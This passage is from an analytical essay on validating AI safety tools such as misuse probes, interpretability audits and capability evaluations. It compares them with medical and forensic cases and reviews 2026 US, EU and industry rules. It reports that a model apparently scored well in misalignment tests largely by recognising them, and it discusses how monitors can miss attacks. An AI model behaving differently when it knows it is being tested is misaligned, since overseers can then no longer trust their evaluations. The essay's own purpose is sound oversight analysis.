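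The outside judge matters because evidence about safety tools usually leaves room for interpretation. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low, but had little confidence that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. A company that reviewed only its own work might well have reported only the first finding. An outside judge also needs a standard set in advance, as some of the FDA's full approvals of cancer drugs showed.

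Barez and colleagues also recommend some everyday conditions. Users of an interpretability tool should track its performance on live data, and the system should fall back to cautious responses if the tool fails. Developers should also test safeguards against attackers who know exactly how the safeguards work, a condition that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' early red-team data didn't meet.

Conditional use takes effort, and it is better than early use only if someone can tell when a developer has broken the conditions. A condition that nobody checks does no more than a warning would. Conditions may also make an unproven tool look respectable, as the FDA's public list did for antibody tests.

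### The cases side by side

The table below compares the cases on the features relevant to these arguments. For apps and drugs, which don't flag anything, the third column shows whether anyone tracked similar patients who didn't use the product.

| Case | What a result could trigger | Were unflagged cases checked? | Warning or enforced limit? | End date | Who judged success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
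| Misuse probes in Claude | A second classifier, then a refusal or a weaker model | Not in live traffic; red-teamers looked for misses | Enforced by software | None | Anthropic, with some outside testers |
| Interpretability in Anthropic's audits | More investigation, or support for a release | Only in models with planted faults | Auditors' own rules | None | Anthropic |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations at Anthropic | Stricter safeguards, or release without them | Partly, by outside evaluators | Voluntary company policy | None | Anthropic; METR reviewed some reports |
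| Epic's sepsis alert | A doctor's attention and treatment | Yes, in an outside study published three years after release | Recommended thresholds | None | Epic, then university researchers |
| Toronto kidney program | Nothing | Yes | Enforced: doctors didn't see the results | End of the silent trial | The hospital's researchers |
| OpenAI's text detector | An accusation of cheating | Not on real essays, as far as OpenAI has published | Warning | None set; withdrawn within six months | OpenAI |
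| COVID-19 antibody tests | People dropping precautions | Later, on samples of known status | Warning | None until May 2020 | Manufacturers, then the FDA |
| German health apps | Treatment that insurers pay for | Yes, usually in a comparison group | Enforced by law | 12 months, normally 24 at most | BfArM |
| US cancer drugs with accelerated approval | Treatment | Usually, in a confirmatory study | Enforced by law | None for the approval; the FDA can now set study dates | The FDA |
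| Police face matches | An arrest | No | Warning; enforced in Detroit since 2024 | None | Police, and sometimes courts |

Text detectors, antibody tests and face matches each gave people a result they could use to do something serious, with little more than a written warning against doing so. Some people did it anyway. In Claude, no teacher or detective comes between the flag and the response, so nobody downstream can ignore the limit on using the flag.

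The pattern is suggestive, but we can't use it to estimate how often warnings fail, because officers and teachers who obey them rarely make the news. The cases with enforced limits also had failures, such as when a German court put the unproven migraine app back in the directory.

The AI safety cases are weakest on end dates and judges. None had an end date, and Anthropic made the final judgement in all three. They did better than the police and the text detector at searching for misses, because developers paid people to look. Only the Toronto program met nearly every condition, and it did so by running in shadow mode, where its results affected no one. That works for a diagnostic program because patients still get normal care, but a misuse screen in shadow mode lets every attack through.

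### Where the medical comparison fails

Medicine provides most of the working examples of conditional use, but several of its methods depend on conditions that AI developers don't have.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour in tests, apparently in large part because it recognised them. Clinical trials are less vulnerable to this problem because a tumour can't recognise a trial and shrink in response. Patients can behave differently when doctors are watching, but the comparison group does too, so researchers can subtract the effect. Testers of an AI model have no such group, since every copy of the model may recognise the test.

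True cases are also much rarer, or nobody knows how common they are. In the Michigan study, about 1 hospital stay in 15 involved sepsis, so researchers could expect to find 100 cases by reviewing about 1,500 stays. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, finding 100 means correctly labeling about a million requests. For a model that secretly works towards a catastrophe, there may be no natural cases to study.

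Drugs also stay the same while researchers study them, so a three-year confirmatory study is still about the drug that patients are taking. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5 between February and June 2026, so a 12-month study of the first would have ended long after the third came out. Duan found that even an update to the same model can spoil a probe. Validation of a procedure would probably stay relevant for longer than validation of a particular probe. A developer could show, for instance, that retraining the probe after each update and testing it on new attacks reliably restores its performance.

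Medicine also divides the work among people with different interests. A company makes the drug, a regulator judges it, doctors prescribe it and an insurer often pays for it. Anthropic, by contrast, makes its models and the probes that monitor them, runs the probes, decides whether they are good enough and earns money from the release. Its staff may be sincere, but everyone in this arrangement who can block a release also stands to gain from it. METR can disagree publicly only if Anthropic doesn't use its right to veto a review.

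In some ways, AI developers have an easier task than doctors. They can plant faults in a model, run the same model thousands of times under slightly different conditions, and return to an earlier probe if a new one is worse. A drug company can't give a disease to a thousand identical patients to test a drug. Developers can therefore collect in days some of the evidence that would take years to collect in medicine, so the differences between the two fields are a poor reason to test less.

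### What current rules require

The main American rules require developers to describe their safety work, but don't set a standard for how accurate safety tools must be. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how they use outside parties in those assessments. It also gives them 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the payments news site The Paypers, reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will also have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

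Neither law sets a minimum sensitivity or a maximum false positive rate, so a developer could comply with either while using an evaluation that misses half of what it looks for, as long as it described its methods honestly. Publication lets outsiders criticise a weak method. Incident reports reveal a missed danger only after something has gone wrong.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028.

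Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. This rules out tests much worse than those other developers use, but even the best available test may not have been validated.

The US standards due by 31 January 2027 come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and report to an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The standards are not government standards,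 and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

The companies added dates in December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company has promised that by 31 December 2026 it will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. Each company therefore sets its own minimum, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

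None of these laws or promises creates a provisional status for safety tools, with a trial period and a deadline for the developer to show that the tool works. Under the dated commitments, a company could choose to put something similar into its own standards in January by specifying the evidence each tool needs before it can support a release.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could assess controls it helped to design, or agree to examine only a few controls, and customers might mistake a favourable report on those few for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the problem is real. The narrow audit would be a new kind of capability caveat, with its limits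 stated in the scope section, where few customers will look.

Desai welcomes a new service from the AICPA, an association of accountants, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. The service combines a conventional examination of a company's controls with technical tests that the assessors repeat every quarter. Repeating the tests may matter more than how thorough the first audit was for tools that can stop working when a model changes.
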